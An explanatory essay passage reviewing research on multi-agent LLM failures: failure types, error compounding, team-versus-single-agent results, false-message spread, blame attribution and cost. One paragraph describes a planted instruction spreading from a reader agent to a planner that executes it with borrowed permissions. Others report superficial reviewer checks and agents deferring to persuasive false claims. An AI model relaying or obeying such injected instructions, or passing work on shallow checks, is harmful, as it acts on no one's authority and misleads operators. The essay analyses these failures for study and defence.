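*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) catalogues failures in 1,642 traces of complete runs from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. The runs mostly used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Experts read 150 of the traces and grouped the problems they found into 14 types. Annotators labelled samples separately and revised the definitions of the types until they largely agreed, with a kappa of 0.88 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). A language model then used the definitions to label all the traces.

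| Where the failure arose | Share of failures | Common examples |
|---|---|---|
| System design | 44% | Repeating finished steps, not recognising when to stop, ignoring the task's requirements |
| Coordination between agents | 32% | Acting against stated reasoning, drifting off the task, not asking for missing information |
| Checking the result | 24% | Incorrect checks, incomplete checks, stopping too early |

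In one run, an agent had read which format a login name required but didn't tell the supervising agent, which kept submitting the wrong name and never asked for clarification. Checks by reviewing agents were often superficial. In a team that wrote a chess program, the reviewing agent checked that the code compiled, but not that the program followed the rules of chess.

These shares don't measure how much harm division itself causes, because a single agent can also repeat steps or stop too early. They also don't show that teams have to fail this often. When the researchers redesigned one software team's review process, its success rate on a set of programming tasks rose from 25% to 41%, though it still failed at most of them.

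Follow-up work has found further problems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) examined teams of agents with separate owners and records. Three of the 14 failure types, including the loss of a shared conversation's history, don't arise in such teams, but new ones do, such as failing to discover that another agent has the capability a task needs. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), one chain of agents produced a confident probability although no later stage had checked whether the earlier evidence had substance. In another team, criticism from other agents suppressed a correct minority view.

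### How errors build up along a chain

If a task has n steps that each succeed with probability r, and one failure ruins the result, the whole task succeeds with probability

P(success) = rⁿ

If each step succeeds 98% of the time, a ten-step process succeeds about 82% of the time and a hundred-step process about 13%. This assumes that failures are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier error.

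Errors compound in the same way when a single agent takes ten steps, but dividing the work adds handoffs. If ten components each take one step, and each of the nine handoffs between them preserves everything important 99% of the time, the success rate drops from 82% to about 75%.

A checker can recover some of this loss, but it can also introduce errors, for example by "correcting" a total that was right. Let p be the share of steps that are wrong, d the share of those that the checker repairs, and a the share of correct steps that it spoils. The error rate after checking is

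p(1 − d) + (1 − p)a

The check helps only if it repairs more errors than it adds, which requires pd to be greater than (1 − p)a. With p at 2% and d at 80%, a must be below about 1.6%. A checker that spoils 0.5% of correct steps raises the success rate of the ten-step chain from 82% to 91%. One that spoils 3% lowers it to 71%, even though it repairs four out of five mistakes. As with false alarms, this happens because correct steps far outnumber wrong ones.

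*Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) calculates that when agents work in parallel, the upper limit on the failure rate grows in proportion to the number of agents, as it does in a chain of contracts. A coordinator that detects 80% of the errors would lower that limit by 80%, not counting any mistakes the coordinator adds.

### When several agents outperform one

In December 2025, researchers mainly from Google tested how much arrangement matters. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, ran 260 combinations of model, task set and arrangement. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

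- **Independent:** agents work separately, and a program joins their answers without comparing them.
- **Centralized:** an orchestrator assigns the work and checks what comes back.
- **Decentralized:** agents discuss the problem with one another over several rounds.
- **Hybrid:** an orchestrator directs agents that can also talk among themselves.

All the arrangements had the same tools, instructions and total computing budget, so each team member had less computing power to use than a single agent. The table shows the average success rates for a single agent and for two of the four kinds of team.

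| Task | Single agent | Independent team | Centralized team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 55% | 63% |
| Web research | 32% | 21% | 32% |
| Office tasks | 63% | 56% | 62% |
| Planning in a Minecraft-like game | 57% | 17% | 28% |
| Repairing software | 52% | 44% | 51% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | 35% | 28% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while others follow the news or estimate the effect on operations. In the planning game, each step depends on the one before. A single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the wall. A centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that everyone could already see, and it spent much of its budget on messages about this unnecessary work.

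Using a team changed performance by an average of −0.3% across all tasks and kinds of team. Teams tended to help less, or do harm, where a single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time. That pattern held up best under the study's statistical checks. However, decentralized teams made a small gain on office tasks, where a single agent scored 63%. Two of the six task sets had only 20 tasks each, so small differences on those mean little.

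The study's best-known figures are that errors grew 17.2-fold in independent teams and 4.4-fold in centralized ones. These factors are estimates, from the text of the traces, of the extra work that coordination failures caused. They are hard to interpret for independent teams, whose members didn't coordinate at all. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. A coordinator still seems to help, since centralized teams left out necessary information much less often than independent ones (8.3% against 24.1%). But adding conversations between the agents raised coordination failures from 1.8% in centralized teams to 12.4% in hybrid ones.

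Kim, Gu and colleagues later repeated the web research test with GPT-5.2 and two Gemini 3 models. The best team raised GPT-5.2's score only from 45% to 48%, but it raised Gemini 3 Pro's from 36% to 50%. The researchers' formula for choosing an arrangement had picked the best one in 87% of earlier cases held back for testing, but it wrongly picked the hybrid team for all three newer models. Developers have since released considerably stronger models, so an operator would do better to test arrangements on its own tasks than to rely on the formula.

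### How a false message spreads

In a chain of components, an error can only move forward, but when components all read one another's messages, it can also return to one that has already seen it and look like confirmation. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) planted a false statement in one agent's instructions and measured how many others adopted it. The share rose one step at a time in chains, while repeated exposure made adoption more likely in more connected groups.

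Suppose each message that contains the statement persuades an agent with probability q, independently of the others. After k messages, the chance that the agent has adopted it is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If q is 0.3, this is 30% after one message and about 66% after three. But all three messages may repeat the same original mistake, and then together they are no better evidence than the first alone.

An error can spread widely if each affected component passes it to more than one other on average. If each sends messages to four others and 30% of them adopt the error, the average is 1.2 and the error tends to grow. A check that blocked a third of these messages would reduce the average to 0.8, and most errors would die out after a few steps.

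*Safety and Fairness in Agentic AI Depend on Interaction Topology* (2026) reports that more capable models question false statements less often. In its experiments, large models reached almost total agreement and corrected hardly any errors, while small models stayed more independent. The paper suggests that large models write more persuasive explanations, which makes the others more likely to defer. It is a position paper, so its general claim needs more testing, but the claim fits the evidence that capable models tend to make similar mistakes.

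Hostile messages can spread in the same way. If the reader repeats a planted instruction in its summary, the planner receives it from a trusted component instead of an outside source. The planner may then carry it out using permissions that the reader lacks, or pass it to components that trust the planner, so an instruction written by someone with no authority is treated as if it had some. Labels that preserve the original source, like those in CaMeL, can prevent this. An operator can also have each component treat the others' messages as information to check, but checking takes time, and a planner that rechecks everything gains little by delegating.

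### When every owner can show that its part behaved

After sending the wrong quote, the company may want to know who should bear the loss. Suppose it rents each component from a different supplier. The reader's supplier can show that the price was in the file, the coder's supplier can show that the arithmetic was right, and the reviewer's supplier can show that the figure matched its source. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a similar difficulty in government "the problem of many hands", where many officials contribute to a decision and it is hard to hold any of them responsible.

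Even with complete activity logs, somebody still has to work out which step caused a failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several methods for identifying the agent and the step responsible. Most analyse the trace of a run without considering which agents could communicate. On Who&When, a 2025 collection of annotated failures, the best of the methods first tested named the right agent about 54% of the time and the right step only 14% of the time. Newer methods and models may well do better.

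Some methods rerun a failed task with one step changed to see whether it then succeeds. This can show that the step contributed to the failure, but not that its owner was at fault. The quote would have been right if the reader had included the date, the planner had asked for it, or the reviewer had checked it, so rerunning the task with each step changed in turn would implicate all three.

To choose between them, the company needs to have recorded who had which duty before anything went wrong. Useful records would include:

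- what each component had to guarantee, and what it could assume about its inputs
- the exact messages that crossed each interface, with the model versions and instructions in use
- who approved each connection, and any later change to it
- who was responsible for requirements that apply to the whole system, such as using prices that are valid on the day

In this case, the records would probably show that the company never asked any supplier to check dates, so the company was responsible for the gap. The records might also help prevent another accident. *The Ineliminable Anchor* argues that checks between components must bring evidence of wider consequences to someone who can act on it, and the person responsible for the whole system is the obvious choice. Where suppliers keep their own logs, the company should require access to them in its contracts, because a supplier will have little reason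 to volunteer logs that reveal a mistake.

### What division costs

A company would have to pay for all this in addition to the components. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that teams of agents needed 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent for the same performance. Anthropic reported in 2025 that its multi-agent research system used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. The company considered this worthwhile for valuable research that agents can do in parallel, but few companies would pay as much to have a routine letter written.

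Division can also make a system slower. In the Google-led study, a single agent took about seven turns on average, while centralized teams took 28 and hybrid teams 44. Some turns can run in parallel, but a reviewer can't start until it has a draft. The researchers' formula implies about 157 turns for a team of ten, but that is an extrapolation, since they fitted the formula to much smaller teams.

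The loss of capability is harder to avoid. A single agent keeps everything it has read in one context, whereas components have to compress what they know into messages and can lose details, as happened with the heading in the price file. Sending the whole file would preserve the heading, but it would use more compute and give every component information that the design was supposed to withhold. This is close to Ngo's concern that some work depends on an overall understanding that is hard to split among components.

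Software developers have already responded to these problems. Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, writes that by 2025, experience with coding agents had shown that teams of agents were the wrong tool for focused programming. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published advice that year titled *Don't Build Multi-Agents*.

Companies will probably keep teams of agents for work that benefits from them, such as searching many sources at once. A reviewer that rarely finds anything is easier to cut, because it adds cost and delay to every letter, while its benefit is preventing accidents that nobody then sees. If the 45% threshold holds for future models, single agents will outperform teams on more tasks as they improve. Oversight would then be the main reason to pay for separate components on those tasks.
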